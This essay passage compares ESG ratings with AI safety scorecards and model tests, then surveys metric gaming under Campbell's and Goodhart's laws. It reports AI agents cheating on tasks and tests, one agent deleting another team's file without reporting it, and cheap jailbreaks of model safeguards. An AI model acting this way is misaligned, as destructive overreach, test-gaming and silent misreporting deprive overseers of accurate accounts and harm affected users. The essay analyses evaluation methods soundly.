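An invented example shows how raters can produce more information by specialising. Suppose a rater that studies only pollution or only labour recognises good performance in that subject 80% of the time, while a rater that studies both recognises it in each subject 40% of the time. Neither type ever praises a bad company. Two specialists, one for each subject, then detect good performance in each subject 80% of the time. Two generalists produce less information because they repeat each other's work. If their misses are independent,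 the chance that at least one detects good performance in a given subject is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 64%.

But the specialists' ratings would be uncorrelated, because a company's pollution is unrelated to its treatment of workers. The generalists' ratings would agree more often, so a regulator who judged the market by agreement would prefer the generalists, even though they are the less informative pair.

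The model also predicts that competition can make ratings less informative. If an investor will buy shares only after good news on both pollution and labour, a pollution rating is useless without a labour rating. A specialist then has little power to bargain over its fee, whereas a generalist can sell a rating that is useful on its own. So when investors care most about ESG performance, raters may cover both subjects in less depth instead of specialising, and investors may learn less.

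Azarmsa and Shapiro assume that raters tell the truth and publish separate scores for each subject. These assumptions are reasonable for large investors, who often buy several ratings and use the category scores. They are less reasonable for someone choosing a pension fund by one overall grade, who would not know that the rater had looked only at pollution.

It is also doubtful how much of the real disagreement comes from specialisation. Azarmsa and Shapiro suggest that specialisation could explain the 38% that Berg and colleagues attribute to scope. But much of that figure comes from MSCI's relevance scores, and MSCI covers all three parts of ESG. Azarmsa and Shapiro acknowledge that most raters are generalists, although a few concentrate on one area, as the Carbon Disclosure Project does on the environment. An extension of their model suggests that using different data on the same subject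 can also be useful, but this would not justify disagreement about simple facts, such as who chairs a board.

A fall in disagreement among raters can be interpreted as good or bad. Kim and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that existing raters disagreed less after Sustainalytics entered the market in 2010 and interpreted this as an improvement in quality. Quality may have improved if the new competitor made the other raters more careful. On Azarmsa and Shapiro's account, the fall could also mean that raters had started to assess the same things. Deciding between these explanations would require a separate check on whether the ratings became more accurate.

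Such checks are rare. Tayan describes one, a 2022 study by Raghunandan and Rajgopal, which found that companies in funds with high Sustainalytics ratings had worse records of obeying labour and environmental laws than companies in other funds. Of the six raters that Berg and colleagues compared, Sustainalytics agreed most closely with the rest. Its ratings are meant to measure financial risk, so the study does not prove that they fail to do so, but it shows that agreement with other raters does not guarantee that highly rated companies behave well.

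### Standardising ratings or standardising facts

Regulators could end most of the disagreement by making every rater use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, argue against this because it "would set in stone an imperfect measure". Raters would have no reason to look for better indicators, and companies would have a single fixed target to manipulate.

A standard method would also need official weights, but one investor may care most about climate change and another about discrimination. The usual practice of taking a weighted average also lets better treatment of one group offset worse treatment of another, which few people would accept. Suppose a company scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of gay employees, an average of 40 with equal weights. If it then treated women worse, scoring 50, and gay employees better, scoring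 30, its average would still be 40.

Berg, Jay and colleagues are critical of current ratings, and estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of a score. But when they used other raters' scores to filter out noise in one rating, its relationship with share returns more than doubled in strength. This is evidence that the ratings have some information in common, and that it is useful to investors. It is weaker evidence that the ratings measure harm to workers or the environment, since raters could share a view of which companies will prosper, or make the same mistakes.

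Their alternative is to standardise what companies disclose, require raters to explain their methods, and have raters sort their results into common categories. Raters could then use the same injury rate even if they disagreed about how much it matters. Experience with compulsory disclosure suggests their overall grades might still move further apart, but investors could see why.

An investor with access to the separate indicators could choose the subjects and weights, and compare raters only on how they measured each subject. Large funds can already do some of this if they buy detailed data from several raters. People who choose a fund by its overall grade mostly have to accept someone else's weights.

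## Disagreement among AI safety and value scores

Comparing AI companies by their safety grades is much like comparing investments by their ESG ratings, but with fewer raters and far fewer companies. The raters also judge different things, since some read companies' policies and others test their models.

### The company scorecards

The Future of Life Institute sorted the evidence for the July 2026 edition of its index into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers graded the companies only in domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to whistleblowing and another to a company's legal structure. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six results, so the four existential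 safety indicators together count as much as the ten information sharing indicators.

The letter grades also depend on rounding. On the American scale the institute uses, a B− is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3. Anthropic scored 2.66 and received a C+, so the institute evidently rounds down. If it rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would get a B−, xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) would get a D− instead of an F, and OpenAI (2.28) would get a C+ instead of a C. One passage of the institute's report already gives OpenAI a C+.

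*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower scope. It rates how much a company discloses about its main model, including the training data, the computing power and how people use it. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, but the researchers also introduced new indicators and added companies, so the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive.

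SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates only the frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. In its July 2025 ratings, which it has since updated, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked the five companies' frameworks in the same order, except that they put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. This similarity only weakly confirms SaferAI's ratings, because the institute had borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drawn on its evidence. The one difference is equally weak evidence that the two raters disagree, since Google DeepMind and Meta had both revised their frameworks in the meantime.

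Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, rates models instead of companies. It reports separate results for 17 tests, on subjects from help with biological weapons to flattery of users. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. One test uses 25 scenarios to measure how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

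### Where the scorecards disagree

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index. The table's last column gives cheating rates for some of their models, from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Runs in which the agent cheated, selected models, December 2026 |
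|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 46 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% each |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 35 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google | 2.01 (C) | 41 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 31 | |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | 26 | |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 14 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 32 | |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 18 | |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.79, much higher than the average of 0.54 between ESG raters. But eight companies are too few for a firm estimate. Leaving out DeepSeek raises the correlation to 0.93, and if the eight were a random sample, the true value could lie anywhere from close to zero to nearly one. The two indexes also overlap, because the AI Safety Index gives credit for some kinds of disclosure.

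DeepSeek comes fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety, probably because the two scores cover different things. It has published detailed papers on how it builds its models, which earns points for transparency, but it has no safety framework. Google and OpenAI also swap places between the two rankings, though only six indicators out of 100 separate them on the transparency index.

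Anthropic leads in five of the AI Safety Index's six domains, so it would stay first under almost any set of weights. The weights matter more for lower-ranked companies. xAI failed on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, but it did better than both on risk assessment and safety frameworks. If the institute dropped the current harms domain, xAI would be about level with the two Chinese companies and might overtake them.

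Some of the disagreement is about measurement, even among reviewers on the institute's own panel. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published little about whistleblowing. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies either. All three failed the governance domain. ESG raters also have to decide how to score a company that publishes nothing.

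Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls. The dispute is partly about scope, since the index rates the developer and not the thousands of firms that use its models. One indicator scores developers on whether they stop users from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. Mistral can fairly object that this builds a view about open models into the score. But most customers may not add controls even though they can, and Mistral also scored poorly in domains where openness is no obstacle, such as governance.

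Google's results depend heavily on whether a rater looks at the company or at its models. The Future of Life Institute put the company close behind OpenAI. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cost under $300 each. On this test Google did about as poorly as xAI, which the institute had given a failing grade.

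Both results could be right, because a company can have a thorough policy and a model that is easy to manipulate. The comparison also depends on which model represents the company, since a single company grade can't describe models that behave very differently. In Gray Swan's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and a third Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, was between them at 18.6%.

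Berg and colleagues had the raters' separate indicators, so they could calculate how much of the disagreement among ESG ratings came from scope, measurement and weight. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade a whole domain at once, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a reviewer who gave a C considered an indicator unimportant or thought the company had done fairly well on it. Scope seems to cause most of the disagreement between AI scorecards, though this is hard to judge without those details. For ESG ratings, measurement was the largest source.

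### Weakened promises and military work

In the 2026 edition, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own, but under its revised policy it would only consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received a B− for its framework, the best grade in that domain.

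The two judgements are compatible because the panel graded companies against an absolute standard, and a framework can get worse while remaining more detailed than its rivals. But someone who wants to know whether a company will keep its promises may learn more from the change than from the grade. The index shows whether each company's overall grade has risen or fallen since the previous edition. However, the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use between the two editions, so a company's grade could fall even if its conduct stayed the same.

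Military use made the choice of scope especially visible. The US military used AI to help select targets in its campaign against Iran, and one strike reportedly killed around 120 children at a school in Minab. Reports linked Anthropic's model to the strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

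The panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" but still ranked the company first. Military use was one of nine indicators in the current harms domain, which made up a sixth of the overall score. If the institute had made military use a seventh domain and given Anthropic an F with no points, Anthropic's score would have fallen from 2.66 to 2.28, which is OpenAI's present score. However, OpenAI would also have been graded on its own military work. SaferAI's ratings and the transparency index are not designed to judge military work, so a reader who cares most about opposing military AI can learn very little about that issue from a high rating in either.

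Two raters who both included military use could still grade the same contract very differently, because they could disagree about how to measure its safeguards. Amodei treated a human's final decision as a sufficient safeguard. A critic might ask how long the human had to check the target and whether they could realistically reject the machine's advice. The reviewers' comments explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships.

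### Tests of similar behaviour

Tests of models can disagree, as company grades do, even though the tests count what a model does. The result depends on the situation the model is put in and on what the tester divides the count by.

Two days after Gray Swan launched its tracker, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests about fraud, hacking and invasion of privacy from real conversations and gave each one to every model five times in an offline environment. Other AI models judged whether the answers had helped. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked second best, complying in 8.4% of runs, but a Moonshot model was among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test.

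Arena and Gray Swan may not have tested the same Kimi model, but their results would not conflict even if they had. Arena tested whether a model would help a user do harm, while Gray Swan tested whether it would cheat on a harmless job. A model could be good at recognising a fraudster's request and still delete a colleague's files to finish a task. The comparison groups also differed. Arena left out closed models such as Claude and GPT, so Kimi's second place there does not show how it would compare with them.

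Arena's results also depend heavily on the counting rule. The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs, but it complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five runs. The first number may suit a company that wants to know how a typical conversation will go, and the second is better for one worried about persistent criminals. If every run had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, the second figure would have been about 95%. So MiniMax's failures were concentrated in certain requests, and it refused others quite consistently.

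Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after using a tool. A test that checks only the final answer would count these cases as safe, although the agent might already have sent a message or opened a private file.

FAR.AI and Gray Swan both test how well a model's safeguards resist attack, but FAR.AI reports the attacker's cost and Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's figure for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Neon and a 25% chance against Astra. Arena's results suggest that repeated attempts are not fully independent, so the real figures could be lower. Even so, a small chance per attempt does not imply that an attack is expensive.

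The largest disagreement is between two audits of cheating on computer-security tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 tasks and found that 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one such test, Cybench. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, while Kouremetis's is a share of successful runs. On average, the 22 models passed 41.5% of tasks and solved 26.1% without cheating, so successful cheating made up about 15.4% of all runs. Counting all runs removes more than half of the gap, but the rate is still about 50 times NIST's. The audits also differed in models, tasks and detection methods, any of which could explain the rest.

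### What the tests measure

The weaknesses of these tests carry over to company scorecards. The AI Safety Index uses several sets of safety benchmarks in its current harms domain, and some reviewers noted that companies with strong benchmark results had still released products linked to serious harm.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the problem more generally in *Measuring What Matters*. 29 experts reviewed 445 tests of language models to see how well each measured what it was meant to measure. Many tests relied on vague or disputed concepts, or used tasks that also required unrelated skills. For example, a model might fail a reasoning test because it put a correct answer in the wrong format. Only 16% of the tests used statistical methods to check whether differences between models could be due to chance. If a test has a small sample of questions, two models may swap ranks when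 a developer repeats it with new questions, and this can look like disagreement between raters.

Another problem is that safety tests mostly look for known dangers. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of their 210 tests this way. Another 33 searched for new examples of known types of danger, and only two looked for unanticipated dangers. Two tests could therefore agree that a model is safe because neither includes the situation in which it fails. Only 72 of the 210 tests came with a statement of which risks they left out.

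Weights may also matter more for these tests than they do for ESG ratings. Yu and colleagues propose adjusting refusal rates for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests.

Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of requests in a large collection of real conversations, and hateful or toxic ones made up 0.14%. The formula gives about 11 harmful answers about self-harm per million requests and 69 hateful ones, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. It does not show which problem is more urgent, because it ignores severity, and one answer that encourages suicide may do much more damage than six insults. Only 36 of the tests distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled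 reason for their levels.

Agreement between safety tests can be misleading too, because their scores may rise together as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' results on safety tests with a capability score that summarised each model's results on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some others, such as those on several tests of social bias, did not.

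Two safety tests that both track capability will tend to agree even if neither measures safety well, just as two crime-prediction tools will tend to agree if both rely on arrests. However, capability may make a model safer in some respects, since a model with more accurate knowledge has fewer errors to repeat. The practical question is whether a safety score gives an overseer any information that a capability score would not.

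Ren and colleagues tested models that are now old, and later evidence is mixed. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that models trained to reason step by step scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. The safety score in that comparison was therefore not just a second measure of capability.

### When the wording changes

Raters disagree with each other, and a single rater can also get different answers from the same model by changing how it asks.

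Scale AI tested whether models would use a dangerous tool when they were under pressure to finish a task. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the tool in 2.2% of cases. Under the greatest pressure, the rate rose to 10.5% when the tool's name made the danger obvious and to 40.3% when the name sounded harmless. The model might have avoided alarming words more than harmful actions, or the harmless name might have led it to misjudge what the tool did. An overseer would want to know which explanation is right, because a model that misunderstands a tool needs a different remedy from one that understands it and uses it anyway.

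Questionnaires about values have also given inconsistent results. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models a popular political quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with statements. The models' answers changed when the researchers rephrased the instructions or let the models reply freely instead of choosing an option. People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a quiz, so the free replies are probably the better guide to what users will see.

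*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found similar instability in tests of whether a model's values resemble those of a particular culture. The results depended on how the researchers presented the questions. A model's similarity to a culture on some issues also did not reliably predict its similarity on others. A rater who reports that a model has "German values" may therefore be describing only its answers to a few questions in one format.

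But not every study has found such instability. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics for *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They rephrased the questions, translated them, and compared multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones. The large models they tested were fairly consistent, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The studies may disagree partly because they used different questions and models. The lower consistency on controversial topics is still inconvenient for raters, because overseers most want to know a model's values on those topics.

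These three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact results may not apply to current ones. But more capable models are not necessarily much more consistent. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures how consistently 15 agents behave when a task is repeated or slightly changed. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A rater can check consistency with little effort by asking each question in several ways and publishing the spread of answers along with the average.

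## How measures are gamed

When a score affects someone's pay, budget or career, that person has a reason to raise it by whatever means is easiest. This problem is separate from disagreement among raters, which can occur even when a company does nothing to influence its scores.

### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell studied how governments could tell whether their social programmes worked. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he warned that the more officials use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". He called these two laws, though people now cite them as one, Campbell's law. Under the first, the indicator loses validity, and under the second, the schools, police forces or factories it measures start to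 do worse work.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He began with Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the election results, although the city took elaborate precautions against electoral fraud and few against a false census. He argued that this was because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census.

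Campbell's police example illustrates both claims. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Campbell cites the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found that officers sometimes failed to record a complaint, or recorded it only after solving the crime. Suppose a force solves 200 of 1,000 burglaries, a rate of 20%. If it leaves 200 unsolved burglaries out of its records, it reports a false rate of 25%, although it treats burglars as it did before.

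Skolnick also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. The indicator had changed how burglars were punished, and after a false confession the police had no reason to look for the real culprit.

In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each child's test score improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that they had delivered higher scores on that test, which was the agreed goal. This may have been a fair reading of the contract, but schools are meant to teach children things they can use outside the exam room. Campbell thought that test scores could be good indicators under normal teaching, but stopped being so once they became the purpose of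 teaching.

Soviet factories could game their targets while reporting accurate figures. Planners had found total weight and number of items useful for summarising a factory's output, but then made them official goals. Nail factories made their largest nails when the target was weight and their smallest when it was number. In either case, builders could go without the nails they needed.

Campbell's last case is the body count in Vietnam. Early estimates of enemy casualties were too large to believe, so the American military began to count only bodies left on the battlefield, a more cautious and verifiable method. Commanders then judged units by the count, which gave soldiers a new goal of having bodies to report. Campbell partly blames this goal for the massacre of villagers at My Lai. A reporting rule can hardly explain a massacre by itself, and he gives no direct evidence of the soldiers'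 motives. But the count is still a warning to reformers, because the military introduced it to make reporting more honest.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang quote a popular version of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart came to it independently. Goodhart's law corresponds to Campbell's claim about lost validity, but it doesn't address whether the activity itself gets worse.

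*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a measure and its goal can break down: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to work against the overseer.

**Regressional.** Choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. Suppose a ministry gives each hospital a score M, which is its true quality V plus some random noise N:

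M = V + N.

True quality follows a normal distribution around an average of μ. The noise is independent of quality and follows a normal distribution around zero, with the same variance as quality. A hospital's apparent excess over the average is then

M − μ = (V − μ) + N.

The two terms on the right have the same distribution, and the ministry knows only their sum. It has no reason to expect either to be larger, so its best estimate is that each makes up half:

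expected V = μ + (M − μ) / 2.

If the average is 60 and a hospital scores 80, its expected quality is 70. The same is true of any group of hospitals that the ministry picks for their high scores, since on average half of their apparent excess is noise. When the variances differ, the real part of the excess is

variance of V / (variance of V + variance of N).

On a cautious reading of Berg, Jay and colleagues' estimate, noise accounts for 60% of the variance in ESG scores. If so, companies that score 20 points above the mean are really only 8 points above it on average.

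Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four variants. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) points out that the top scorer is still the best choice, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that an overseer can correct the estimate with ordinary probability theory. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that this variant is just unavoidable error and not what Goodhart's law is about. However, an overseer who forgets to correct for it can draw the wrong conclusion. If the noise is fresh each year, the hospital that scored 80 can expect to score 70 next year, and the ministry may accuse its managers of complacency.

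The mild result also depends on huge errors being rare enough compared with huge differences in quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if they are too common, the highest scores can go with lower quality. For example, a hospital that reports an average emergency wait of 90 minutes may be excellent, but one that reports two minutes has probably recorded its waits incorrectly.

**Extremal.** A relationship that holds over the usual range may fail outside it. Suppose hospitals where surgical patients stay four days give better care than those where they stay eight, because infections and delays lengthen stays. A ministry that looks for the shortest stay may find a hospital that discharges patients after one day, before they are well, a risk it could not have seen in data from ordinary hospitals.

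**Causal.** An overseer can raise a measure without affecting the outcome it wants if the two only share a cause. For example, well-managed companies may both treat their workers well and publish detailed sustainability reports. A regulator that makes every company publish a detailed report will get more reports, but badly managed companies may treat their workers no better.

**Adversarial gaming** happens when the rated party, or someone else with different aims, exploits the measure. A police chief who knows that the mayor watches the clearance rate can tell officers not to record hopeless cases. Sometimes the reward itself creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, which may not be true, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them to collect the money.

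Discounting high scores corrects for ordinary noise, but it does little to stop deliberate gaming. A police chief scored on complaints, for example, can hide enough of them to offset the discount.

### Targets in the English health service

The English health service provides better evidence than Campbell had, because researchers could compare England with its neighbours. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave each NHS trust, which runs hospitals or ambulance services, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, but a few key ones mattered most. Three-star trusts could earn more freedom from central control, while chief executives of zero-star trusts could lose their jobs. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, an ambulance service could get zero stars for missing one key target badly enough.

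Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror". Their shorter article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), gives some of the reported results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who spent over four hours in an emergency department | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April to June 2004) |
| Patients waiting over 12 months for hospital admission | 67,000 (March 1998) | 24 (March 2005) |
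| Ambulance services that reached over 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | 1 of 17 (1999–2000) | 14 of 17 (2004–05) |

Wales set the same ambulance target as England but did not use star ratings, and its response rate stayed at about 50% between 2001 and 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was reported as waiting more than a year for admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The ratings probably had some effect, but England's better figures could reflect real improvement, gaming or both.

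Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In some records, the number of responses jumped just before the eight-minute limit and dropped just after it, which suggests that staff had changed slower times to fall under the limit. Trusts also had discretion over which calls counted, and the share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

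Some hospitals gamed the measure of emergency waiting times by keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put patients' trolleys in hallways and called the trolleys beds. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times.

When a trust reported that it had met a target, ministers could not tell which of four things had happened. The trust might have done well at everything. It might have neglected something that had no target. An eye department in Bristol cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments to see new patients sooner, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The trust might have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose. Some family doctors who had to offer appointments within two working days refused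 to book any further ahead. Or the trust might have missed the target and altered the figures.

Targets can also discourage people from doing better than they have to. Soviet managers learned to exceed the plan by 5% but not by 25%, because planners would raise next year's target. English ambulance services tended to finish just above their 75% response-time target, and critics alleged that some had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people quickly.

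Bevan and Hood do not assume that all managers cheat. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and voluntarily suspended the work. But managers who see a neighbouring trust rewarded for doctored figures may conclude that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. The government also had little reason to investigate, since it wanted good figures, and nobody systematically audited the data.

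Patient surveys are a partial check on reported waiting times. In 2004–05, emergency departments reported seeing 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly, up from 69% two years earlier. The gap is a reason to doubt the official figure, though patients may misjudge how long they waited. The rise in the survey figure suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

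### ESG scores that reward disclosure

Companies can sometimes raise an ESG score without falsifying a figure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, compared 147 self-described ESG funds in the United States with 2,428 other funds from the same managers between 2010 and 2018. The companies in the ESG funds had higher ESG scores despite worse legal records. They were also more likely to disclose their carbon emissions, but they did not emit less.

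To find out why, the researchers tested what predicted companies' scores from two widely used raters, KLD and Asset4 (later part of Refinitiv). They tracked the same companies over time and adjusted for size, profits and debt. Both raters gave higher scores when companies disclosed more. On Asset4's scale, companies scored about 3.9 points higher when they disclosed their direct carbon emissions. Penalties for breaking federal law had no clear relationship with either score, and the amount of carbon companies emitted had little or none.

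A company could therefore publish a very large emissions figure and still expect a better score than if it had published nothing. Scoring companies this way may encourage disclosure, but it would mislead an investor who reads the score as a record of conduct. The scores may measure only financial risk, but 22 of the 25 largest ESG funds told investors that they considered social or environmental issues when choosing companies, without giving profit as the reason.

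The evidence that scores reward disclosure is stronger than the evidence of deliberate gaming. The study does not establish that companies disclosed information to raise their scores. A new sustainability manager, for example, might publish more and also persuade the rater that the company had improved. Because the analysis follows changes within each company, it could also miss a rater consistently giving lower marks to a company that breaks the law every year.

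### Value capture

People who game a measure usually know that raising the score no longer serves its purpose. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can lose sight of the purpose itself. Value capture begins when a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings offer a simpler version, often a number. The simpler version then comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances.

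Value capture differs from a company's capture of its rater in that the measure changes people's aims without anyone having to influence the measure.

Nguyen describes a couple who wore Fitbits, which count steps, on a holiday with friends. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal, even though they had come to spend time with their friends. The devices counted correctly and the steps were real, so an auditor would have found nothing wrong.

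His longer example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking, schools had different missions, such as academic research or serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about which kind suited them. Afterwards, schools that followed an unusual mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants. Administrators could dislike the ranking and still try to raise their school's position, an ordinary response to incentives. The applicants did not cheat either, but many stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and came to treat the highest-ranked school that would take them as the best one for them.

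Groups can be affected too. Nguyen cites the Human Development Index, whose creators published it with a long report on how much it left out. Governments mostly ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no reward depended on their rank. This case is less clear than the Fitbit example, because a minister may want to avoid the embarrassment of a low rank without believing that the index captures a good life.

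People can use a simple measure without value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a number of steps each day, check after a few months whether it has helped, and choose another goal if it hasn't. The danger is that people still profess their old values but judge every decision by the number. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous's *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen said he had gone into philosophy to think about the meaning of life, but then became obsessed with journal rankings and wrote papers that bored him.

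Value capture would also make other kinds of gaming harder to stop. The Texarkana contractors' excuse caused a scandal because people still remembered that the tests were supposed to measure learning. A school board that had come to care only about scores might have accepted the excuse.

### When gaming is worth the price

Bevan and Hood documented the gaming of English health targets but did not want to abolish targets, and wrote that nobody would want to return to the earlier waiting times. Bevan had some stake in the star ratings because he had helped develop them, but the record of weaker systems supports him. In 1992 England adopted a public health strategy called *Health of the Nation*, with targets for problems such as heart disease and accidents. *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health* describes an evaluation which found that the strategy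 had almost no influence on local policy by 1997. Local managers had more urgent concerns. Likewise, few people would have gamed the American volumes of social indicators, because no decision depended on them.

Some gaming may be acceptable if a measure also leads to real improvement. Suppose an ambulance service used to reach 500 of every 1,000 urgent calls within eight minutes and now reports 760. Even if 60 of those were late calls whose times it altered, it still reaches 200 more patients in time. The Audit Commission checked records at 55 English trusts and found errors, but concluded that they did not undermine the national trends in waiting times.

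The calculation has to include harm that the target does not measure, such as longer waits in villages that have lost their ambulance depot, or the Bristol patients' loss of sight. Some harm may also take longer to appear. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* reports critics' complaints that the four-hour target hurried departments so much that junior doctors lost chances to practise skills. The government relaxed the target from 98% to 95% of patients in 2010, and a year later made it one of several indicators. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, argue that governments impose tight targets because they distrust professionals, and that the targets may deepen the distrust.

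*Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) found that gaming of a six-hour target varied over time and between the four sites studied. An overseer therefore can't assume that gaming will stay at a tolerable level from one year to the next, and needs regular audits to know what the level is.

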